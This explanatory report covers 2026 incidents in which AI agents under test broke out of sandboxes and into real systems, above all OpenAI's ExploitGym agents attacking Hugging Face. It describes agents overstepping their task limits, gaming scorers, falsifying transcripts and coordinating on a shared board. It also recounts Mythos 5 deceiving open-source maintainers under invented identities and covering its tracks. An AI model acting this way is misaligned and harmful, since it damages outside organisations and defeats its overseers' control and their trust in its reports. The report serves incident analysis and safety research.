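# Autonomous AI attackers and defenders in cybersecurity: how many incidents to expect and how security practice changes

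## What counts as an autonomous AI security incident

An autonomous AI security incident is a breach of computer security in which an AI system does much of the work with little or no human direction. Breaking into a network used to require a person at a keyboard, but during 2026 AI agents broke into the networks of real companies and at least one government, sometimes because criminals had instructed them to and sometimes because a test had gone wrong.

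An AI agent is a language model with tools. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can run commands, open web pages or send email, then use the results to choose its next step, continuing for thousands of steps if necessary. Guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom stresses that agents work towards "underspecified objectives", meaning that a person supplies a goal and the agent fills in the rest, possibly in ways the person doesn't want. For example, the agencies note that an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might switch off security updates because they force a restart.

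### How an ordinary intrusion proceeds

MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of intruders' methods, sorted into fourteen stages from reconnaissance to "impact", meaning damage. Four of these stages are enough to describe most intrusions: the intruder gets in, gains higher privileges, spreads to other machines, and steals or damages something.

Suppose a dental practice has an online booking page, a computer at reception and a server full of patient records. The booking page has a vulnerability, which is a flaw that weakens its security. An exploit is a working means of using that flaw. If the software's maker does not yet know of the flaw, or has not yet fixed it, the flaw is a zero-day, and the practice has no fix to install. Often an intruder needs only a credential, which is a password, token or key that proves an identity to a computer. The receptionist's password may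 be on a sticky note under the keyboard. AI agents have credentials too, and the Australian agency and its partners warn that thieves can steal them when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or guard them badly.

The receptionist's login shows only the appointment book, so the intruder looks for an administrator's rights. The rule of least privilege limits what an intruder can do with a stolen login, because it gives each person, program or agent only "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks" (*least privilege* entry, glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). With better rights, the intruder moves from the reception computer to the records server (called lateral movement), then copies the patient files or scrambles them for ransom.

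A sandbox is a computing environment in which code or an agent runs without access to anything outside it. A dentist who opens a suspicious attachment on an old laptop with no network connection has improvised one. A threat model is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which paths are open to them. The dental practice's threat model might fill half a page and include a thief after patient data and a former employee whose login still works. Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating, recovering from and reporting a security incident. At the practice, someone might notice a login at 3 a.m., unplug the machine, work out which files were taken, restore the backup and tell the regulator.

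AI agents have not added a stage to this sequence. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an early comment from the SANS Internet Storm Center on the July 2026 intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, called the techniques "mundane". The agent used exposed credentials and zero-days to reach a database, a chain that any defender would recognise. The novelty was that an agent assembled the whole chain without supervision.

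### Three kinds of incident

A containment failure is an incident in which an AI system reaches systems or networks that its operator meant to keep it from. The cases that made headlines in 2026 happened during capability evaluations, which test the most a model can do. Developers often run these with the model's usual safeguards off, which leaves the sandbox as the main protection. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares two such failures. In the OpenAI test that ended with models inside Hugging Face's systems, the models reportedly reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day, which took skill. In a set of Anthropic tests they needed none, because a misconfiguration had reportedly left the environment connected to the internet all along. Both count as containment failures if containment is defined as *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes, as a rule that the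 entire system must keep enforcing on every action, identity and data flow, rather than as a closed environment that holds the agent.

A company's own deployed agent can also exceed its permissions when no one is testing it and no outsider is attacking. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens its catalogue of agent failures with this case. The agent evidently had the technical access to delete the database but not the authorization. The Australian guidance gives an invented example of the same gap. A company gives an agent write access to every file so that it can install patches, someone outside the IT department asks it to patch the machines and "clean up the firewall logs",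 and the agent deletes the logs. Small versions of this already happen in daily life. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waitlist to someone else's AI assistant.

*Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* reports more worrying experiments by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Irregular gave agents routine tasks, such as document research and backup maintenance, in a simulated corporate network. In the scenarios it tried, agents found and exploited vulnerabilities, raised their own privileges to disable defences, and got secrets past leak-detection software, though nobody had told them to do any of this. The experiments show that office agents can behave this way, but not how often they do, because Irregular chose the scenarios and the network was simulated.

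In a deliberate autonomous attack, people launch AI agents that carry out the attack with little or no human direction. Furze gives the example of a government in the Asia-Pacific that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. No barrier failed on the attacker's side, because the attacker meant to release the agents.

Some cases fit more than one category. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data to an outsider. A criminal who used that trick would be attacking a company through its own agent, which would exceed its permissions on the criminal's behalf. Another case, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), was both disobedience by an agent at work and a containment failure. An agent that OpenAI was using internally was instructed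 to post its results only to Slack, the office messaging service, but it spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could publish a proposed code change on GitHub.

### Degrees of autonomy

At the low end of the autonomy scale, a person uses AI for single tasks, such as drafting a phishing email or explaining an error message, and does everything else by hand. Further up, an agent does the work and a person makes a few decisions, such as which company to attack or whether to move from reconnaissance to stealing data. At the top, the person only sets a goal and the agent does the rest.

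Researchers divide this scale differently. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, uses two categories, one for incidents where the user took part in every decision and one for incidents where the agent led the task. Kumar and colleagues use four labels for the 487 records in their registry: assistants, copilots that need approval before they act, semi-autonomous systems and fully autonomous systems.

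Kumar and colleagues report that, among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those with a fully autonomous system and 24% of those with a semi-autonomous one. The share was only 8% for assistants, and the same for copilots that needed approval. They say the data cannot support the conclusion that autonomy makes agents several times more harmful. The registry mixes real-world events with flaws that researchers found and reported to vendors. Real-world events have mostly caused harm by the time anyone records them, while only 2 of the registry's 199 vendor-reported flaws involved harm. The fully autonomous group has 33 records of real-world attacks and spontaneous failures, and the copilot group has two. The differences in harm rates may therefore largely reflect how each kind of case came to light. Nobody knows how many agents of each kind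 were running, either.

The scale also omits who decided to commit the crime, because it measures only who chose the steps. A thief who points an agent at a particular company delegates nearly all the steps but still decides to steal. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff had set the agents a test, and the agents broke in as a way to solve it. Both events belong at the top of the scale, although a person intended the crime only in the first.

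### Breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration

Headlines about "rogue" and "escaped" AI cover events that differ considerably in seriousness. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Oliver Sourbut, 9 October 2026) proposes four types, arguing that without them people misunderstand each other and may overreact to some dangers while underreacting to others.

Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery. It is not specific to AI, and criminals have done it for decades with viruses and phishing emails. Sourbut puts the cost in the trillions of dollars a year but considers the problem largely manageable. Breaking out means getting past the barriers that contain an AI system. The Hugging Face agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into another company's servers, but either can happen without the other. A criminal's agents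 break in without having broken out of anything. The OpenAI agent that went to GitHub against instructions broke out, and there is no report that it broke in anywhere.

Sourbut counts those two types as having happened. He calls the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". In a full escape, a system would keep running where its developer cannot stop it, for example from a copy of its own parameters on somebody else's machines. An agent that has only broken out of a test usually still depends on the developer's computers, so the developer can end the run. In insider infiltration, a system would use its legitimate access to an organisation against that organisation. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, urge government agencies and their contractors to plan for this now, since models there get access to classified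 information and restricted networks much as cleared staff do.

There has apparently been no full escape since October. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, sorted the year's headlines into an exploited sandbox, a misconfigured test, a case of misplaced trust involving the coding tool Cursor, and a controlled study. None of the four is an escape in Sourbut's stronger sense.

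It is less clear whether infiltration has already happened, because people disagree about how to interpret known events. By early September, a podcaster's viral essay had described three secret AI "civilisations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* recounts the most dramatic part of such accounts, in which the third civilisation took over part of OpenAI. He finds the reality behind talk of agent "swarms" relatively mundane. If the dramatic reading were right, something close to infiltration would already have happened at OpenAI, which built the agents. But Sourbut still listed infiltration as hypothetical a month after the essay was published.

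His line therefore seems to hold as of early December 2026, more firmly for escape than for infiltration. A lack of reports is weak evidence in either case. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do. An insider would be especially hard to spot because actions under a trusted agent's identity leave logs that look legitimate, as the Australian guidance points out.

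### One event, several labels

If an agent gets out of a test environment and into someone else's server, an engineer may consider it a test fault. A cyber security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* took that view in July, blaming "carelessness on the part of the engineers" and saying the system did exactly what it was told. On this view, the remedy is a better test environment, and one misconfiguration counts as one fault however many servers the agent entered.

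The owner of the server sees a break-in and will want to know whom to hold responsible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a group of US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records after the Hugging Face intrusion. It is harder to say what crime, if any, a company commits when its agent breaks in without being told to than what crime a human intruder commits. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

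The Institute classes the summer's test incidents as loss of control. It rates them Level 2 on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of control. An incident reaches Level 2 when it has passed from the test environment into real systems and several pieces of evidence indicate the same worrying behaviour, in this case acquiring resources without authorisation. Under this label, the remedies are continuous monitoring of agents and common standards for disclosure. Many AI safety researchers would add alignment, the effort to make models pursue what people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan expect more from control, meaning security measures that work whatever goal the model is pursuing.

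The labels conflict less than the disagreement between their users suggests. The Loughborough expert denies that the AI chose to escape, but the Institute's Level 2 does not require such a choice. Engineers can lose control of a system through carelessness, even if the system has no intentions of its own.

The count depends heavily on how an incident is defined. Anthropic's review of its own tests found three incidents, which involved six test runs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes only failures that concerned a person using or encountering a deployed agent, so it would probably exclude a breakout from a laboratory test. Kumar and colleagues include security tests and harmless demonstrations, and they record each campaign once, however many victims it had. Real harm occurred in 184 of their 487 records, so using the total as a count of harmful cases would overstate them by a factor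 of more than 2.5.

The label given to an incident also determines who handles it. In *AI Incident Management* (May 2026), Raunak and Cihon sketched how NIST might divide the work. One workstream would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems, where AI is the object. The other would cover misuse and malfunction, where AI is the subject, and would focus on harm to national security and public safety. This second workstream would include a state using a commercial model to run a hacking campaign and a test agent breaking into a stranger's server, along with chatbots that flatter their users or make things up. The victim of either break-in would still need ordinary cybersecurity help to deal with the intruder in the network.

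## How OpenAI's test agents came to break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets for training and testing them. On 16 July 2026 it reported a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to a system of AI agents, but the company did not yet know who was running them. Five days later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own.

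The agents came from a test of how well two OpenAI models could attack software. They spent roughly two and a half days in Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that serve its users, according to a longer Hugging Face report from late July, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

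The outside investigators took no fee, but they depended on OpenAI in other ways. They had six days at its offices and about 1,300 agent transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading, and they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It also set the period under review, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out. Nearly everything the investigators read dates from 7 July or later, so the account of May and June relies almost entirely on OpenAI's word.

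### The test and its missing safeguards

The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent a piece of software with a vulnerability, which the agent must turn into a working exploit. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. The instructions say that an agent will fail if it gets the flag through anything other than the named vulnerability.

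About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. Among other things, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents.

Customers get GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers, separate systems that detect and block dangerous hacking. OpenAI switched these off for the test because they would have blocked it too. It also left out the standing instructions that tell a model in its commercial coding product to stay within bounds. These omissions seem to have mattered a good deal. OpenAI later measured how often agents taking ExploitGym attacked infrastructure outside their task, and in preliminary experiments the commercial setup could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the classifiers but think they would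 probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

As far as the investigators understand, though, neither model had been specially trained never to refuse. Whatever restraint the models had learned in ordinary training was too weak to stop them once the outer safeguards were gone.

### From May to 13 July

The events that led to the break-in began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it referred to files on Google Drive and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept working on the task and eventually tried to reach the internet through one of its few tools, an internal service from which agents install software packages. It failed, but it left a file on the service.

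Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note there on purpose: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and started writing their own. By 26 May, with help from the notes, agents had used a flaw in the service to get onto the internet. A month later, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service, and at the start of July their traffic brought it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these weeks as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

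The notes were back within about a day. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible posted a request for ideas, and within three hours 53 agents had exchanged more than a thousand messages. On 9 July, agents reached the internet through a zero-day in the rebuilt service. They also took over someone else's test application on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used it as a base. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them.

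Early on 11 July, the agents found a way to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. According to OpenAI, the agents' code ran on 41 production workers, which are server processes that handle jobs such as preparing a dataset for display. In under 13 hours, the agents went from one worker to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets.

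Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its records. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day:

| Date | Recorded actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The total covers the whole campaign, including work on 9 July before the agents had any Hugging Face credentials. An attacker that can make thousands of attempts can succeed even if most of them fail. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' actions "went nowhere", in Hugging Face's words, but that together they gradually opened a path.

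At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. This left the attack much weaker even before Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected its test with the break-in.

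### How separate runs came to work together

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox. But agents need software packages, and letting every sandbox fetch them from the public internet would have been riskier and less reliable, so OpenAI had all the sandboxes get them through the same internal service. That service could reach the internet, and it did not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent in one sandbox could leave information there for agents in other sandboxes to read.

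Until early July the agents also shared a single credential for the service. OpenAI removed it from new runs after the outage, which closed one route to the service's administrator rights. But runs could still see traces of one another, and agents could still leave messages because the minimal rights needed to install a package were enough.

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI attributes this collaboration to training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool, and thinks the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. During training, an agent would typically leave a note to help it remember something, and another agent would find the note and infer that other agents were present.

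The board preserved information after individual agents stopped running, so the project could last longer than any single run was allowed to. The agent that started the board on 8 July later ran low on the computation OpenAI had allotted to it. About ten hours after its first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger allotment. The old agent sent its notes to the new one, which went on to hand out hundreds of assignments.

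Agents also ran experiments that would have made no sense for an agent working alone. One volunteered to try forcing its own environment to restart, which the others hoped would help them cheat. It said it would report back but never did, and within ten minutes other agents were posting warnings not to repeat the attempt. Agents near the end of their budgets often took such risks, sometimes after others had pressed them to.

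The agents coordinated poorly. They overwrote each other's files and ignored each other's requests to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. They also accepted goals from one another too readily. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

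The exposed credentials were a weakness outside OpenAI. Agents had tried to open Hugging Face accounts, apparently without success, and the site had rejected some of them as bots. On 10 July, the agents found 14 user credentials in a public dataset that allowed the holder to upload material. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services that agents entered with exposed credentials during the incident. To reach Hugging Face's internal machines, the agents also needed zero-days in the way the company processed datasets.

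### Impossible tasks and very long runs

Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that set. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Many of the unsolved tasks probably have no solution. It is hard to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited, and ExploitGym's developers unintentionally included some that cannot. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit as intended, yet only 22% of tasks are unsolved. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so some tasks may count as solved although no model solved them as intended.

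An agent with an impossible task cannot score honestly. It could stop and say so, but OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. The tasks also gave the agents a reason to turn to the package service. An agent trying to exploit a program will naturally look for other versions of it, or for instructions online, and the package service was the closest thing they had to internet access.

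To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI gave some agents far more room to reason than its customers can buy, and many ran for several days. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the board. The effects of time and task difficulty are hard to separate, because an agent stops when it solves its task, so those still running on the third day are mostly stuck.

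The number of runs also mattered. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the 1,200 on the board were a small minority. Most runs didn't produce this conduct, but there were so many that enough of them did for the break-in to happen.

### Reward hacking

OpenAI classifies the agents' behavior as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In an old example, an AI playing a boat-racing game got points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle the same few targets instead of finishing the race.

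The problem comes from the way developers train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and an automated grader scores the result. Training then makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader checks only the result, a shortcut that produces the right result gets the same score as doing the task as intended, so training makes the shortcut more likely too.

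OpenAI went back through its training records and found cases where agents were rewarded for breaking out of a task's limits. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test from outside but not see. It found a flaw in the setup, got hold of the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time from there. It also received a positive reward. OpenAI presumably wanted neither result, but the rewards in effect trained the model to break out of such limits.

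Cheating and probing the surrounding infrastructure both became more common during the training that led to the research model. Unauthorised communication by agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. The model was also in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, so an agent that used them to finish a task may have been rewarded.

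This is good evidence that the habits came before the break-in, but weaker evidence that they caused it. OpenAI searched its records after the fact, using a monitor tuned to find kinds of conduct it already knew about. It has not published an experiment in which it trained a similar model without rewarding the shortcuts and gave it the same test. In its summary, OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". The outside investigators could not check this, because OpenAI had left training out of their remit.

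### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's first explanation, in July, had been that they broke in to steal the answers. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents took four hours to develop a universal cheat that would produce the flag for any ExploitGym task.

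The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym. Their chains of thought, the running text in which a model works through a problem, show that the paper led them to expect the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. So instead of simply submitting the flags, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and they hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked.

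The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. It found that 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned task solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for around 60 agents and finding solutions or earlier attempts for roughly 30. The investigators did not check the labels closely, and the two motives overlap, since an agent might want an earlier attempt to see how it was scored. OpenAI's first explanation therefore had some basis but was incomplete. OpenAI acknowledged in its August summary that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag.

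OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had got its flag, and the scorer that the agents expected did not exist. They could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed, so the break-in gained them nothing.

The agents' reasoning also shows that many of them understood the attack was not part of their task. The investigators found repeated statements that Hugging Face was outside the task, and no case of an agent concluding that the attack was part of it. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none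 tried.

At least 20% of the agents showed interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries. The faked entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. However, the transcripts are the main evidence of what the agents did, and more skilful fakes would have been harder to spot.

### How rare was it?

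OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. Wijk and colleagues agree that all three mattered. Their account closely matches OpenAI's on how a stuck agent looked for a way to cheat, found the package service and then found the board.

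The investigators did not endorse the word "rare" and could not have, because their remit excluded whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern. But what they learned is evidence against the message board being a freak event. The agent that started the main board did not know that others had set one up about five hours earlier by a different method. Several OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create such boards since at least May.

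OpenAI's own evidence also suggests that none of the three ingredients was a coincidence. More than a fifth of the benchmark had never been answered correctly, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other notes on a shared board for two months. After OpenAI erased the board and closed the flaws it knew about, agents rebuilt the board and found another way out within days.

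By 28 July OpenAI had found nothing else in its records as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, and agents behaved this way far less often with its commercial safeguards on. The attack therefore seems to be an outlier in how far the agents got, but much less of one in how they behaved.

Some observers think OpenAI still understates the problem. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that the company treats the problem as mostly mundane and that its technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. The shorter summary that OpenAI published with the report does quote some. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

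Cotra draws the strongest conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Her impression is that the incident is more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She grants that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but she worries that agents with the same abilities could have hidden from people if they had focused on people instead of on a scorer. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

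## Other tests in which AI models reached real systems, and the dispute over the cause

OpenAI's admission on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to start checking its own test records on 23 July. By the next day it had found three break-ins. Meta confirmed one in August, and Google confirmed three in September. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported that an agent it was testing had tried to trick real people into running malicious code.

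None of these agents needed a zero-day to get online, as OpenAI's had. The connection was already open, usually by mistake.

### Break-ins during Irregular's tests

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and another at OpenAI, all happened in test environments from Irregular, a security testing company. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the company's incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic had also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, and had left off the safeguards that ship with its public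 models.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. The search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August while staff were assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe. It could not have relied on the victims to report the intrusions, because the two organisations it managed to reach in July hadn't noticed them.

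In September Anthropic published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disconnected its own target from the network, which made the task impossible. It tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going. During the run, it got into an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator rights with a password it found there, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its budget.

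The other three incidents date from April or later. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company instead. The model made this mistake in four runs. In the most aggressive one, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, deleted an account and copied chat histories.

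The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, the model reached the internet, ran a series of checks and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems, where it took files and installed a remote-control script. It stopped after recognising the company as real.

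Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It spent most of the run trying to open an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database.

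Irregular told the other developers about their own cases in late July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case on 4 August. The test's fictional target happened to share a name with a real web address, and the model broke into the real site through a basic flaw. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. The model's instructions had wrongly stated that it had no internet access.

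Meta confirmed its case a day later in a statement that Huo (2026) called "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and did not name the victim. The model also changed the victim's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, which relies on reporting by The Information. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

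Google's three cases happened in May, again in an exercise whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped each time as soon as it identified the company as real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model took no information. Google had known about the break-ins since late July but did not think they required public disclosure, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). It confirmed them on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had learned of them.

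### The UK institute's 122 runs

Anthropic's September assessment leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported separately. AISI, a government body that tests what advanced models can do, covered the incident in its study of 122 runs.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made 122 attempts, including 43 by Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI switched off the developers' hacking filters and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

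According to OpenAI, AISI instructed the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. AISI did not specify what the agents could do on the open internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists this omission among the five possible contributing factors in AISI's technical report. AISI authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, and it counted two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside those networks and the task did not require them.

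By that standard, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they were not 19 separate attacks.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. According to a diagram from the technical report, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise. Willison (2026) thought the episode unsurprising, given the set-up. The agent invented several people and used one of them to vouch for the code. It also emailed the project's maintainers under false names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.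 A maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public who did run it used an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Agents also left material for one another, much as OpenAI's agents had done on their message board. One publicly posted offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed. OpenAI attributed its own agents' collaboration partly to training that rewarded teamwork, but that can't be the whole explanation if models also use material left by another company's agents.

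AISI discovered this on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, and nobody had been watching the agents' actions in real time.

### How the agents got online, and what they made of it

The cases differ both in how the agents got online and in how they treated signs that a target was real.

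| Case | Route to the internet | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Misconfiguration | Assumed that the machines belonged to the exercise |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | Recognised a real company but assumed it had permission |
| Anthropic, research model | Misconfiguration | Explained the signs away for hours, then stopped |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Misconfiguration | Explained the signs away throughout |
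| Google, Gemini | Misconfiguration | Stopped, according to Google |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Misconfiguration | Unclear from Meta's August statement |
| OpenAI, Irregular test | Misconfiguration | Took the site for part of the simulation, according to OpenAI |
| AISI, mainly Mythos 5 | Deliberate access | Mixed evidence, according to AISI |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Zero-day | Many agents knew that it was outside the task |

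Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a model discounting evidence that it was acting on real systems. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided the internet was probably simulated and published the package. When security scanners installed it, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

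### Poor security or misaligned behaviour

Many observers blame the incidents on carelessness. Security practitioners interviewed by CSO Online in October 2026 said that the laboratories had skipped basic precautions. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards. Sabin gives a likely reason for the mistakes. A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

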